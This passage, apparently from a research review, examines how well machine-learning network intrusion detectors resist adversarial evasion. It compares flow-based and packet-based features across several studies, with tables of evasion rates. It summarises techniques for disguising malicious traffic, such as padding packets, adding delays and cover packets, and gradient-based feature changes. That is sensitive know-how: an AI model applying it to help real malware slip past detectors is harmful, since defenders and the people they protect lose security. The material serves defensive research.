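- The countermeasures followed fixed rules, and nobody adjusted them to defeat the coarse classifiers.
- A web page has to deliver its content quickly. Malware that checks for commands once an hour can wait, and its messages may be so small that padding them to a benign total costs little.
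- The observer knew all the possible pages, and the recordings left out complications such as browser caching and overlapping visits.

The goal is also easier for malware in one respect, because its traffic only has to resemble some benign traffic, whereas a countermeasure that protects browsing in general has to make many pages look alike. The finding that large differences in totals take a lot of overhead to hide should carry over to floods and large thefts of data, but it gives little reason to expect the same of small command-and-control messages.

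The findings of Dyer and colleagues do not support Nadeem and colleagues' expectation that MalPaCA will resist evasion. Nadeem and colleagues cite that work to argue that coarse features are hard to hide, though they add that the claim needs more study. But MalPaCA's "coarse" features are the sizes of individual packets and the gaps between them, and the classifiers that Dyer and colleagues tested on packet lengths alone were among the easiest to defeat.

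Later work on website identification suggests that an intermediate level of detail can work well. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Subverting Website Fingerprinting Defenses with Robust Traffic Representation*, improved average accuracy on defended traffic by 8.9% over the best earlier method. According to *Lightening the Load* (2025), their method counts packets in each direction in 44-millisecond slots, which smooths out small timing variations but keeps bursts. *Towards Robust Multi-tab Website Fingerprinting* (2025) also reports robustness to various defences, using summaries at several levels of detail.

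Gong, Cai and colleagues (2024) find in *WFCAT* that fine timing also reveals information despite strong defences. They capture this information in a histogram of the gaps between packets, which keeps the small gaps that a 44-millisecond slot would merge but discards their order. These newer methods also use different neural networks, so their results can't isolate the effect of granularity.

### Predictions that experiments could test

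The arguments on both sides lead to predictions about when a coarse detector should have an advantage. Each prediction assumes that the detectors being compared cover the same packets and have the same false positive rate.

- If dilution matters, detectors that use averages should resist an attacker who changes a few packets, and lose most of that advantage when the attacker spreads the same number of extra bytes over every packet.
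- If totals protect the defender because malware cannot shrink them, coarse detectors should do best against floods and large transfers. They should do worst against connections smaller than normal traffic, which the attacker can pad.
- If the links between summaries are an obstacle, coarse detectors should look stronger when attackers alter packets than when they alter feature values freely.
- If the advantage comes from learning, a fine detector should catch up when its training discourages reliance on details that are cheap to change. More training data may also narrow the gap. A coarse detector that stays ahead despite both would suggest that the robust rule is too hard to learn from fine features.
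- If collisions are common, coarse detectors should have lower clean accuracy on attacks that differ from benign traffic mainly in the order or timing of packets, and no retraining on the same features should recover the loss.

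## Experiments that alter feature values directly

Most of the published attacks that Apruzzese and colleagues tabulated produced no packets. *The Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks Against ML-powered NIDS in a Realistic Scenario* (2025) describes researchers as still working on ready-made feature datasets and neglecting raw traffic.

Researchers alter feature values directly largely because it is convenient. Public datasets often come as tables with one row per connection, so researchers can work without the packets. The standard methods for fooling models come from image recognition, where changing the input numbers changes the picture. With traffic, these methods produce only a list of feature values, and researchers must still find packets that match it. Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), call that step intractable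 by hand. They also point out that checking whether an altered attack still works would require a network like the one recorded, which is hard to rebuild for an old dataset such as NSL-KDD.

If no change within a certain limit fools a model in a feature-space experiment, no real traffic within that limit can fool it either, because real traffic can produce only some of the records the experiment allows. In practice, researchers try only some of the changes, so a good result is encouraging but not a guarantee. A bad result is harder to interpret, because the record that fooled the model may describe traffic that is impossible or harmless. Even when an attacker can make roughly the intended change, the features of the real traffic may differ from the calculated ones. Novo and Morla have measured this difference.

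### Evading detectors that see only ports, flags and totals

Domico and colleagues provide direct evidence against relying on coarse features alone. Their detectors used nine features per connection: the protocol, the two ports, the TCP flags (markers that open, acknowledge or close a connection), the bytes and packets in each direction, and the duration. They trained 16 detectors, four kinds of model on each of four public NetFlow datasets: UNSW-NB15, ToN-IoT, BoT-IoT and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The attacker could only add to its own side of a connection, at most 100,000 bytes, 100 packets and 100 seconds.

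When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the best of Domico and colleagues' four trained attack programs succeeded with 48.9% of malicious records, averaged over the 16 detectors. Three older methods did better under the same limits, at 54.6% to 58.9%, but they are much slower because they search for a new change for every connection. One of them, a brute-force search, reached 58.7%, so evading these detectors takes little sophistication if the attacker can try changes on a copy of the model. These success rates are calculated over all malicious test records, which may include some that the detector would have missed anyway.

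The programs succeeded 71% of the time against a neural network but only 16% against XGBoost, which combines many decision trees that sort records by whether features are above or below certain thresholds. Another passage of the paper puts success against the hardest targets at no more than 6%. Both models used the same nine features, so some of the neural network's failures were avoidable without changing the features. But XGBoost may be weaker than these results suggest. Domico and colleagues think its abrupt thresholds gave their programs little guidance during training, and another kind of attack might not need that guidance.

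Success also depended on the type of attack. When Domico and colleagues raised the limits from zero to 100,000 units, success rose by an average of 18% for floods, password guessing and a small mixed group that includes infiltration. It stayed low for bots, backdoors, worms and ransomware, however much the attacker could add.

This result goes against the prediction that totals would protect best against floods. Each connection in a flood may be small, and these detectors judged connections one at a time. Extra bytes change the ratio of bytes to packets, and delay lowers the packet rate. A summary of the host's traffic over the whole hour might still have revealed the flood, but none of the detectors used one. Domico and colleagues also did not check that the altered floods still worked. Adding many seconds to every connection may make a flood much weaker.

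They attribute the resistance of malware to things the attacker could not alter, such as flags, ports, replies and patterns of DNS queries (requests to look up an internet address). None of the nine features covers DNS, so the protection must have come from something else the attacker could not alter. Ports would be a doubtful source of protection. A model can recognise a bot that uses one unusual port throughout a recorded dataset, but the bot's author could probably change the port.

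Attackers who knew less succeeded less often, though still often enough to matter:

| What the attacker has | Average fall in success | Success against one of the weaker detectors |
|---|---|---|
| The model, and traffic from the target network | – | 92% |
| Traffic from the target network only | 19% | 77% |
| The model only | 21% | 71% |
| Neither | 25% | 64% |

Domico and colleagues recommend combining flow records with packet inspection. They expect flag sequences, details of encrypted handshakes and relations between packets to be much harder to manipulate, but they did not test a detector that uses any of these. Their experiment therefore shows that a handful of totals gives weak protection, but it remains unknown whether finer features are stronger.

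### Two tests with larger sets of flow features

Other detectors use flow records with dozens of features. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a small language model that received each record as a line of text. For the evasion test they used 29 features from UNSW-NB15 and moved each malicious record part of the way towards the average benign record:

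new value = (1 − *s*) × old value + *s* × benign average

For example, if the average benign connection had 60,000 bytes, a step of *s* = 0.2 would increase a 20,000-byte connection to 28,000 bytes. Atif and Ali changed 23 features this way and left 6 categorical features, such as the protocol, unchanged. They tested 15,000 altered malicious records alongside 15,000 unaltered benign ones. The recall figures below are derived from their published F1 scores and false positive rates.

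| Distance moved towards the benign average | XGBoost recall | RoBERTa recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| 40% | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.87 |

At a distance of 20%, XGBoost missed about 55% of the attacks it had caught before. It caught more of them at 40% than at 20%, so larger changes do not always evade detection better. The false positive rates were 0.57% for XGBoost and 0.81% for RoBERTa at every distance, because the benign records never changed. RoBERTa's low rate shows that it did not keep its recall by flagging everything.

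RoBERTa's result at a distance of 100% gives a reason to doubt its advantage. Every changeable feature then equals the benign average, yet RoBERTa still labelled the records as attacks. Atif and Ali draw no conclusion from this result, because the 15,000 records have become one record. Still, it suggests that the average of many different benign connections may not look like any real one, and that RoBERTa was partly reacting to that. They acknowledge that a stronger attacker would imitate a nearby benign record instead of the average.

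RoBERTa also did badly on unaltered traffic from a second network, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where it raised false alarms on 78% of benign connections, compared with 27% for XGBoost. When Atif and Ali trained the models on the second network and tested them on the first, both caught less than 4% of attacks.

Before the evasion test, Atif and Ali removed features that might identify the equipment in the recordings rather than the attack, including the largest and smallest packet sizes. With 36 features, XGBoost had an F1 of 0.997 on the network it was trained on and 0.05 on the second network. With 32 features, F1 on the second network was 0.03, but with 29 it rose to 0.81, while F1 on the training network was still 0.997. Discarding detail therefore had almost no effect on performance on the familiar network and greatly improved it on the unfamiliar one, as expected if the discarded features mostly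 recorded quirks. They ran the evasion test only with 29 features, so it is unknown whether removing the others also made evasion harder.

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* reports tests on a different dataset, ACI-IoT-2023, which has 1.23 million records of traffic from internet-connected devices. The models were a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and two neural networks. Each used 30 features to sort records into 12 classes, one of them benign. The researchers altered the inputs with two standard methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates once which way to push each feature, while projected gradient descent (PGD) recalculates after every small step.

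The random forest was the most accurate model on unaltered records, at 99.98%, but an FGSM change of 0.01 per feature (a hundredth of a standard deviation) reduced its accuracy to 26.8%. The better neural network's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 95.5% under the same change and to 85.4% under PGD. With PGD changes of 0.1, all three models were less than 30% accurate.

These figures don't directly show how many attacks the models missed. The study's recall is an average over all 12 classes, so it equals the accuracy, and a port scan mistaken for a flood counts as an error even though an analyst would still get an alert. The study gives no separate false positive rate. The forest's score of 26.8% is almost exactly the benign share of the test records, 26.9%, which is what a model would score if it called nearly everything benign. That would mean the forest missed nearly every attack, but the study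 also says that it failed to recognize benign traffic, which is hard to reconcile with this reading.

The 30 features include an identifier for each flow, the ports, the protocol, and the date and time of day. A model given the date can learn when the researchers ran each attack, which might explain the near-perfect accuracy and the collapse. Reliance on features like these might also explain why tree-based models did so badly here, when XGBoost was the hardest model to evade for Domico and colleagues, whose attacker could change only three features. A tree that relies on the port is safe from an attacker who cannot change the port, but very fragile if the attacker can change every feature.

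### Whether the rules of network traffic protect detectors

Real traffic has to follow rules that images do not, and these rules might prevent an attacker from changing features enough to evade detection. Sheatsley and colleagues tested this by building the rules into the attack. Their program learned from the training data which feature values occur with each transport protocol, and allowed only those combinations. If the attack changed a connection's service from TFTP, which runs over UDP, to FTP, which runs over TCP, it also had to change the protocol to TCP and reset any feature that TCP connections never have.

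The rules gave almost no protection. With full access to the model, the attack succeeded on 99% to 100% of the NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15 records it was tried on. The same method succeeded on 94% to 100% of images in two datasets where no such rules applied. On NSL-KDD, it needed to change only about four of the 123 input values. An attack that follows the rules from the start therefore seems to lose little effectiveness, unlike the attacks that Grini and colleagues tested.

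Sheatsley and colleagues then restricted the attacker to randomly chosen features of NSL-KDD. The attacker's success rate began to fall when it controlled about 12 of the 41 features, and was still just under 50% with five. They conclude that reducing the number of features may not be an effective defence. They also suspect that traffic models are fragile partly because they have so few features compared with image models, which would be an argument against using coarse records. However, they infer this by comparing traffic with images, which differ in many other ways, rather than by comparing traffic detectors that use different numbers of features.

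The attack's most frequent changes suggest another cause. It very often set the service to IRC, an old chat protocol, and raised the count of files accessed, because both were strongly associated with benign records in the data. A model can learn accidental associations like these from any dataset, coarse or fine. The rules also allowed changes that would stop the intrusion from working, such as turning a password-guessing attack on a file server into a chat session. The models were not very accurate to begin with either, scoring 77% and 75% on unaltered records.

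### Records that contradict themselves

The rules of Sheatsley and colleagues restrict which values may appear together but do not require the values to be arithmetically consistent. Espindola, Santin and colleagues, in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), checked whether altered records were still arithmetically consistent. They used 4,937 denial-of-service attack records from UNSW-NB15, of which a neural network detected 4,788. They used 49 features, 24 for timing and 25 for volume.

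They then tested eight relationships that hold in any record their software computes from real packets. For example, two features both give the total number of bytes, so they must be equal. The variance of packet length must be the square of the standard deviation, and the mean must lie between the smallest and the largest value. If no packets came back from the other machine, every feature that describes returning packets must be zero. All the unaltered records passed.

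The table gives the results for the largest change, which was 10% of a feature's range in the training data. The last column counts only the evasions that broke none of the relationships.

| Features changed | Method | Evasion rate | Evasions that broke a relationship | Evasion rate without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | FGSM | 61% | 58 of 2,942 | 60% |
| Timing | PGD | 60% | 1,618 of 2,872 | 26% |
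| Volume | FGSM | 72% | 3,422 of 3,467 | 0.9% |
| Volume | PGD | 81% | 3,894 of 3,895 | 0.02% |
| Both | FGSM | 61% | 2,867 of 2,910 | 0.9% |
| Both | PGD | 81% | 3,865 of 3,871 | 0.1% |

Nearly every evasion that involved volume features relied on a record that no traffic could have produced. Timing changes look much more plausible, mainly because the checks hardly cover them. Only the rule about returning packets involves timing, and it accounts for every contradiction in the first two rows. A record could pass even if its average gap between packets were impossible for its duration.

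When Espindola and colleagues altered recorded packets and recomputed the features, no record violated the relationships between features. This is expected because the software derives all the features from the same packets. They could not match these records one-to-one with the originals, so they report no evasion rate for them.

The last column does not measure a real attacker's success rate, because neither method tried to keep the records consistent. An attack designed to do so would probably succeed more often, as it did when Sheatsley and colleagues built their rules into the search. The results fit the idea that the links between summaries hinder evasion, but they do not show how much.

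Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection in *A Critique on the (Mis)Use of Feature-Space Attacks for Adversarial Machine Learning*. They applied two popular attack methods to normal and denial-of-service traffic, and suggest that the resulting errors may come from distortion of the traffic classes rather than real weaknesses in the detector. If a change removes whatever made a record look like a flood, a model that classifies the result as benign has hardly made a mistake. They advise "extreme caution" when drawing lessons about robustness and defence from such tests. According to Espindola and colleagues, Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2026) also deal with misclassified records whose features contradict one another, in *Similarity Is Not Enough*. In *Detection of Adversarial Examples by Adversarial Training*, Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2025) question whether training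 a detector on altered feature values prepares it for altered traffic.

### Which results this weakens

The criticism applies most strongly to the *Categorical Robustness Assessment*. Its attacks changed all 30 features independently, including the mean, smallest and largest packet sizes, and the paper acknowledges that they "will still result in broken network packet samples". The random forest's collapse therefore shows how the model responds to altered feature values, but it is poor evidence that anyone could evade the model with real traffic.

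Atif and Ali avoided some contradictions. They ruled out negative values and fractions of packets, and when a record moves in a straight line towards an average, totals that were equal stay equal, but ratios are not preserved. If the example connection, with 20,000 bytes in 50 seconds, or 400 bytes a second, moves halfway towards a benign one with 60,000 bytes in 10 seconds, or 6,000 bytes a second, the new record has 40,000 bytes, 30 seconds and 3,200 bytes a second. The correct rate for those totals is about 1,333 bytes a second. Some of XGBoost's missed attacks may be records like this.

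The near-perfect success rates that Sheatsley and colleagues report are also less certain, because their rules do not link features that depend on each other. They note that many of the timing features in NSL-KDD are derived from one another or are direct opposites, such as the share of connections to the same service and the share to different services. An attacker who controls five random features could therefore change one of such a pair and leave the other unchanged. Their finding that protocol rules alone offer little protection still holds.

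Domico and colleagues' experiment is the least affected by contradictions between feature values. It used nine features, none of them averages, extremes or variances, so the altered values had few ways to contradict each other. The attacker also only added bytes, packets and time, which malware can do. Some inconsistencies remain possible. For example, the method leaves the number of returning packets unchanged, though a server normally acknowledges extra TCP data. The larger uncertainty is whether the altered attacks would still have worked.

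Feature-space tests can also make evasion look harder than it is. They usually limit how far each feature may move, but a real attacker has no such limit, and a single change to a machine can shift many features at once. Verkerken, D'hooge and Volckaert (2026) found that a "minuscule" change on the attacker's host can drastically alter the features, and argue that researchers should reassess the security of machine-learning intrusion detectors.

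## A direct comparison of packet-based and flow-based detectors

Few experiments have used the same attack against both packet-based and flow-based features. The fullest comparison is *Practical Traffic-space Adversarial Attacks on Learning-based NIDSs*, which Han and colleagues posted in 2020 and published in revised form in 2021. They altered packets, recomputed the features, and tested the same six kinds of model with each type of feature. They concluded that the flow-based detectors were "slightly more robust".

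### The two feature extractors

The packet-based features came from AfterImage, the part of Kitsune that computes running statistics of packet size, number and timing. Each time a packet arrives, AfterImage computes 115 statistics, 23 for each of five time windows ranging from a tenth of a second to a minute (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, *Kitsune*, 2018). It groups packets in four ways: by the sending machine's hardware and internet addresses together, by its internet address alone, by the pair of addresses communicating, and by that pair plus the ports.

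Packets lose weight gradually in each window instead of dropping out at a fixed age. A packet starts with a weight of 1, which falls to 2^(−λ*t*) after *t* seconds, and λ is larger for shorter windows. The average packet size is the weighted sum of the sizes divided by the sum of the weights. Suppose the example connection's 100 packets all travel in one direction, half a second apart, and the last one has 1,200 bytes instead of 200. In the shortest window (λ = 5), the average rises from 200 to about 1,020 bytes because the earlier packets have little weight. In the longest (λ = 0.01), it rises to about 212 bytes. The average in a flow record would rise to 210 bytes.

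The "packet-based" features are therefore partly aggregated. Some are nearly as detailed as single-packet features, some are about as coarse as a flow average, and those that cover everything a host has recently sent combine many connections.

The flow-based features came from CICFlowMeter. According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Applications* page, it produces one record for each two-way connection, with more than 80 statistics such as duration, packet count and packet length, and can calculate these separately for each direction. A TCP record usually ends when a packet closes the connection, and a UDP record ends after a timeout, for example 600 seconds. These records are much more detailed than the nine features Domico and colleagues used.

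The two extractors differ in their units, their observation windows and the properties they measure, so granularity alone may not explain a difference in evasion.

### What the attacker could change

The attacker could delay the malicious packets and add cover packets, but could not remove, reorder or resize the original ones. The attacker could add at most one cover packet for every two original packets, and the altered traffic could last up to five times as long as the original. The attacker knew the features but not the model or its classifications.

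Han and colleagues used six sets of attack traffic but published the comparison for only two, saying that these were enough to support the same conclusions. One is a botnet set, in which malware called Mirai scans a local network for devices. The other is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, a flood of traffic from several machines.

They also replayed the altered traffic on a simulated network to check that the attacks still worked. The botnet made the same 8,500 scans and found the same eight devices, but took 2.4 seconds instead of 0.8. The flood's bandwidth fell from 107 to 68 megabits per second, a loss of 36%. They could not measure how much harm the weaker flood would do to its target.

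### The results

The table shows the evasion rate for each combination, with F1 on unaltered traffic in brackets. KitNET, the model in Kitsune, is a group of small neural networks that learn to reproduce normal traffic and give a high score to whatever they reproduce badly. The isolation forest also looks for unusual traffic without needing labels. The other four models learn from labelled examples. The last row gives means calculated from the published figures.

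| Model | Botnet, packet-based | Botnet, flow-based | DDoS, packet-based | DDoS, flow-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KitNET | 99% (0.95) | 39% (0.92) | 56% (0.95) | 32% (0.92) |
| Logistic regression | 55% (0.93) | 41% (0.87) | 71% (0.93) | 37% (0.71) |
| Decision tree | 60% (0.84) | 31% (0.83) | 70% (0.83) | 36% (0.70) |
| Support vector machine | 40% (0.94) | 85% (0.87) | 80% (0.94) | 41% (0.74) |
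| Neural network | 45% (0.97) | 39% (0.89) | 51% (0.94) | 50% (0.72) |
| Isolation forest | 34% (0.94) | 37% (0.93) | 18% (0.87) | 26% (0.94) |
| Mean | 56% (0.93) | 45% (0.89) | 57% (0.91) | 37% (0.79) |

On average, the attack evaded the flow-based detectors less often than the packet-based ones, by about 10 percentage points on the botnet traffic and 20 on the flood. The flow-based detectors were also less accurate on unaltered traffic, with a mean F1 0.04 lower on the botnet traffic and 0.12 lower on the flood.

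Some individual results differ greatly from the averages. With flow features, the support vector machine missed 85% of the botnet traffic it had previously caught, compared with 40% with packet-based features. Random delays alone also evaded the flow-based version more often, 22% of the time compared with 9% for the packet-based version. The isolation forest was easier to evade on both traffic sets when it used flow features. The neural network did about equally well on the flood with either kind of feature.

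The botnet result also depends heavily on KitNET. Without it, the mean evasion rates are 47% for packet-based features and 46% for flow-based ones, so the advantage of flow features almost disappears. Han and colleagues suggest that KitNET is unusually easy to evade because it divides its features into groups, each with its own small network. The 10% of features that their attack exploited most were spread across more than half of the groups. Leaving out the support vector machine instead increases the advantage of flow features to 21 points. With only six models, any one of them can change the botnet result considerably. The flood result depends less on any single model, because four of the six were at least 23 points harder to evade with flow features.

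Han and colleagues tried three other attacks, and these mostly agree with the averages. Random delays evaded 18% of the packet-based detection on the botnet traffic and 6% of the flow-based detection, and 15% and 5% on the flood. An older attack that could see the model's scores managed 40% and 20% on the botnet traffic, and 43% and 25% on the flood. Duplicating packets at random achieved less than 1% on the botnet traffic with either kind of feature, but 20% and 2% on the flood. (These are also means over the six models.)

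### Whether coarser features explain the difference

Part of the flow-based detectors' advantage on the flood arises because the evasion rate leaves out traffic that a detector missed from the start. Four models missed 26% to 29% of the unaltered flood with flow-based features, compared with 9% or 10% with packet-based features. The traffic that the weaker detectors did catch may have been the most obvious part of the attack, which would also be the hardest to disguise.

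Multiplying each model's recall by the share of detections that survived the attack gives the proportion of all malicious traffic it still caught. On the flood, this averages 50% for flow features and 39% for packet-based ones, so the advantage of flow features shrinks from 20 points to 11. On the botnet traffic, the figures are 51% and 41%. The comparison is only rough because the flow figures are percentages of connections and the packet-based figures are percentages of packets.

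The flow-based detectors also had lower precision, averaging 0.85 on the botnet traffic and 0.80 on the flood, compared with 0.94 and 0.91 for the packet-based ones. If the flow-based detectors raised alerts more readily, this alone could have made them harder to evade. A fair test would give both kinds of detector the same false positive rate, as the theoretical predictions assume.

That rate can't be calculated from the published figures. Only 34 of the 10,000 packets in the DDoS test set were benign, too few for false alarms on them to lower precision below 0.99, so Han and colleagues must have included other benign traffic when they measured precision.

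On the botnet traffic, the flow features may not have been coarser than the packet-based ones. The test set had 8,079 malicious packets and the replay had 8,500 scans, which suggests about one packet per scan. If each scan was a separate connection, its flow record covered only about one packet. AfterImage, by contrast, combined packets from many scans by the same machine. The botnet result is therefore poor evidence that aggregation makes evasion harder.

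The attack may also have suited the packet-based extractor better. Han and colleagues say it changes traffic packet by packet because they wanted a method that did not depend on the target's features. It can still affect flow records, which are computed from packets, but an attack designed for flows might also change how many connections the malware opens and how it divides its work between them. CICFlowMeter's separate statistics for replies may also have helped the defender, since the attacker could add packets only on its own side.

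Faults in the software and data add more uncertainty. *A Novel Approach to Network Traffic Analysis* (2025) reports earlier findings that CICFlowMeter treated a TCP connection as closed before it had finished closing, did not accept a reset as the end of a connection, and sometimes confused the source with the destination. The flood came from CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset in which users have reported duplicated packets, wrongly constructed flows and labelling problems, according to *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025). Researchers have since repaired the software and rebuilt the dataset. The original faults could explain some of the flow-based models' poor accuracy on the flood. If so, the loss of 0.12 in F1 would overstate how much performance drops when a detector uses flow records.

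Another weakness is that the botnet traffic may have been too easy to detect. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), a simple statistical test for outliers detected a Mirai infection better than Kitsune did at low false positive rates. The paper treats this as a sign that simple methods can expose problems in laboratory data. A high F1 score on such traffic is weak evidence of accuracy on a real network.

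"Slightly more robust" fairly describes the averages Han and colleagues obtained. The flood results partly support the idea that flow-level detectors are harder to evade, but the experiment can't show that their coarser features were the reason.

### Other studies that used both kinds of features

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison by altering the same packets and testing the same models on both sets of features. Three studies allow rougher comparisons, and none found a consistent advantage for flow features.

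Hashemi and Keller (2020), in *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, built two versions of one detection method. The packet-based version used 29 values from each of 20 consecutive packets, mostly taken directly from the headers, so its features were much more detailed than AfterImage's. The flow-based version used the flow features supplied with CIC-IDS2017. The attacker had a full copy of the detector. At a 10% false positive rate, the packet-based version caught an average of 62% of the altered traffic across 11 kinds of attack, and the flow-based version caught 47%.

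This is the opposite of what Han and colleagues found, but in Hashemi and Keller's other results, a packet-based version of Kitsune caught only 17% of the altered traffic, while two flow-based detectors caught 35% and 36%. The packet-based detectors therefore had both the best and the worst results, which suggests that the choice of model and of individual features mattered more than whether the detector judged packets or flows. The two versions of Hashemi and Keller's own method also used neural networks of different shapes, and flagging 10% of benign packets does not create the same workload for an analyst as flagging 10% of benign flows.

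Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, tested ten models with both flow features and packet-based features. Their attack succeeded against XGBoost 97% of the time with flow features and 59% with packet-based ones. Against one of the neural networks, it succeeded less often with flow features (78%) than with packet-based ones (86%), and against KitNET the rates were almost equal, at 68% and 70%. But they altered feature values rather than packets, and they used a different botnet recording for each feature type, so differences between the two sets of results may come from the recordings.

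Liu and colleagues included Kitsune and a neural network with CICFlowMeter features among their six targets. They reran the attack by Han and colleagues on 12 kinds of malicious traffic. That attack succeeded 34% of the time against the flow-based detector and, judging by the improvement Liu and colleagues report over earlier attacks, roughly 80% of the time against Kitsune. These rates cover all malicious flows, including any that the detector would have missed without the attack.

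The attacker in this test knew Kitsune's features but not CICFlowMeter's, which may explain part of the large apparent advantage for flow features. In Han and colleagues' tests on Kitsune alone, the evasion rate averaged 84% over six traffic sets when the attacker knew all the features, and 56% when the attacker knew none.

The other four attacks that Liu and colleagues tested did not rely on knowing either detector's features, and all four did better against the flow-based detector:

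| Attack | Success against Kitsune | Success against CICFlowMeter with a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random delays | 12% | 22% |
| Random delays and added packets | 42% | 50% |
| Amoeba, which splits and pads packets | 65% | 80% |
| Liu and colleagues' own attack | 92% | 96% |

The last row is less certain than the others because the paper reports 99% for Kitsune in its text but 92% in its table. The models also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the features. Still, it shows that the advantage Han and colleagues found may not hold for other attacks, models and traffic.

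Recent work has not filled the gap. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) uses a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, but it tests only flow-based detectors and alters feature values. It describes altering real traffic as the stronger test.

### Removing the features that the attack exploited

Han and colleagues also tried to make Kitsune harder to evade by giving it fewer features. They ran their own attack against it and scored each feature by how close the attack moved its value to the benign-looking target. A feature's score fell further when the altered traffic evaded detection. They then removed the worst-scoring fifth of the features, which would leave 92 of the 115.

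This defence lowered the evasion rate more than the two alternatives tested. Retraining the model on altered examples labelled as malicious had a small and unstable effect. Ordinary feature selection, which also kept 80% of the features but didn't take the attack into account, helped in some cases. With all three defences, F1 on unaltered traffic stayed within 5% of its original value.

Sheatsley and colleagues had doubted that reducing the number of features would be an effective defence, because their attack still worked when it controlled only a few randomly chosen ones. Their finding is compatible with that of Han and colleagues, who removed the features that were easiest for their own attack to exploit. Han and colleagues' results suggest that which features are removed matters more than how many.

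The defence makes features coarser only by reducing their number. The detector still judges every packet, and the remaining statistics cover the same range of time windows. Han and colleagues tested it only on Kitsune, so they did not find out whether flow-based detectors would benefit as much. They also used the same attack to choose the features and to test the result, and a different attack might exploit some of the features they kept. Later work has applied a similar idea to flow records. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score* (2024), for example, scores features by how easily an attacker could manipulate them in real traffic.

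## Experiments that alter recorded packets

Researchers can avoid impossible feature values by changing the packets and recomputing the features. Recomputing also captures side effects. For example, if a connection's packets are all the same size, adding 100 bytes to every second packet raises the total size, the average size, the largest size and the standard deviation. Any of these changes could make the traffic easier or harder to detect.

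Packets also have a maximum size, usually 1,500 bytes, so a 1,400-byte packet has room for only 100 more. This limit does not constrain experiments that only change numbers in a table of traffic features.

A weakness of recordings is that nothing in them reacts to changes. If a researcher delays a request in a recording, the reply keeps its original timestamp, whereas a real server would have answered later. This is one reason it matters that Han and colleagues also replayed their altered traffic on a simulated network.

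### How much evasion survives in packets

*Flow-based detection and proxy-based evasion of encrypted malware C2 traffic* (Novo and Morla, 2020) gives the clearest measurement of the gap between altering feature values and altering packets. Their detector was designed to find command-and-control connections encrypted with TLS, the protocol that HTTPS uses. The traffic came from 508 public recordings of malware infections between 2016 and 2019. They treated 7,672 connections as malicious because the servers' certificates were on a blacklist, and the other 13,075 as normal. Because the normal connections came from the same recordings as the malicious ones, some may have been malicious connections that the blacklist missed.

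A neural network classified each connection using 86 features, including duration, bytes and packets in each direction, and round-trip times (how long the other machine takes to acknowledge a packet). On unaltered traffic, it was 95.0% accurate, with a false positive rate of 7.3%. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and used FGSM to choose the changes.

| What the attacker could change | Malicious connections missed |
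|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7% |
| Any feature, up or down | 95.0% |
| Duration, up or down | 58.8% |
| Duration, up only | 35.5% |
| Duration, up only, carried out in recorded packets | 26.1% |

Most of the fall from 95.0% to 26.1% came from restricting the attacker's changes to the features, before any packets were altered. Limiting the attacker to one feature accounts for 36 points, and ruling out shorter connections accounts for another 23. Making the change in the packets themselves accounts for only the last 9. Novo and Morla think this last loss occurred because moving packets in time also changes other features, such as round-trip times.

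Larger changes evaded detection more often than the limited change to one feature that produced the 26.1% figure, though Novo and Morla tested these larger changes only as feature values. When the attacker could also increase the byte and packet counts, the detector missed 58.9%. Making every malicious connection five times as long, without consulting the model, had about the same effect (57.9%), and making them 100 times as long raised the figure to 91.9%. A 50-second connection would then last 83 minutes, which may reduce how often the malware can contact its server.

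*The Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks Against ML-powered NIDS in a Realistic Scenario* makes a similar comparison for NetFlow records. It applies FGSM directly to the records, and separately alters the raw traffic before it is combined into records. It reports that altering the raw traffic kept the traffic working and still affected the detector's performance.

### The same padding in packets and in numbers

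Falco tested a much weaker attacker, who cannot see the model, its features or its verdicts. The work, a master's thesis at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia titled *Adversarial Attack contro Network Intrusion Detection System basati su Machine Learning*, used public recordings of botnets and other malware from 2011 and 2017. The detectors, which all worked from flow records, were a decision tree and two models that combine many trees, a random forest and a gradient-boosting model.

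In one test, the attacker added the same amount of padding to packets that already carried data, unless this would exceed the maximum packet size. Falco then made the corresponding change directly in the flow records. The table shows how much malicious traffic the random forest caught at the largest setting, 1,000 bytes per packet. UDP is a simpler transport protocol than TCP and sends packets without first setting up a connection.

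| Malware and protocol | Unaltered | Padded packets | Altered feature values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris, TCP | 86% | 69% | 2% |
| Rbot, TCP | 99% | 91% | 8% |
| Virut, TCP | 99% | 91% | 1% |
| Murlo, TCP | 100% | 75% | 3% |
| TrickBot, TCP | 99% | 58% | 33% |
| Dridex, TCP | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| WannaCry, TCP | 100% | 94% | 92% |
| Artemis, TCP | 97% | 44% | 38% |
| Neris, UDP | 86% | 2% | 0% |
| Virut, UDP | 99% | 31% | 88% |
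| NSIS, UDP | 97% | 15% | 76% |

On TCP, the forest still caught an average of 76% of the traffic with padded packets, but only 33% with altered values. Falco attributes the difference to the maximum packet size, which limits real padding but not the altered totals.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap appeared even with tiny amounts of padding. At 2 bytes per packet, which almost any packet has room for, the forest caught 98% of Virut's TCP traffic when the packets were padded and 7% when the values were altered. A likelier reason is that the edited records gained bytes for every packet the infected machine had sent, including those that only open, acknowledge or close a connection, while the real padding didn't change those packets. The record of a failed connection attempt, which carries no data, would therefore grow only when the values were altered. The edited records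 also kept their old packet-size statistics while their totals rose, which made them inconsistent in the way Espindola and colleagues described.

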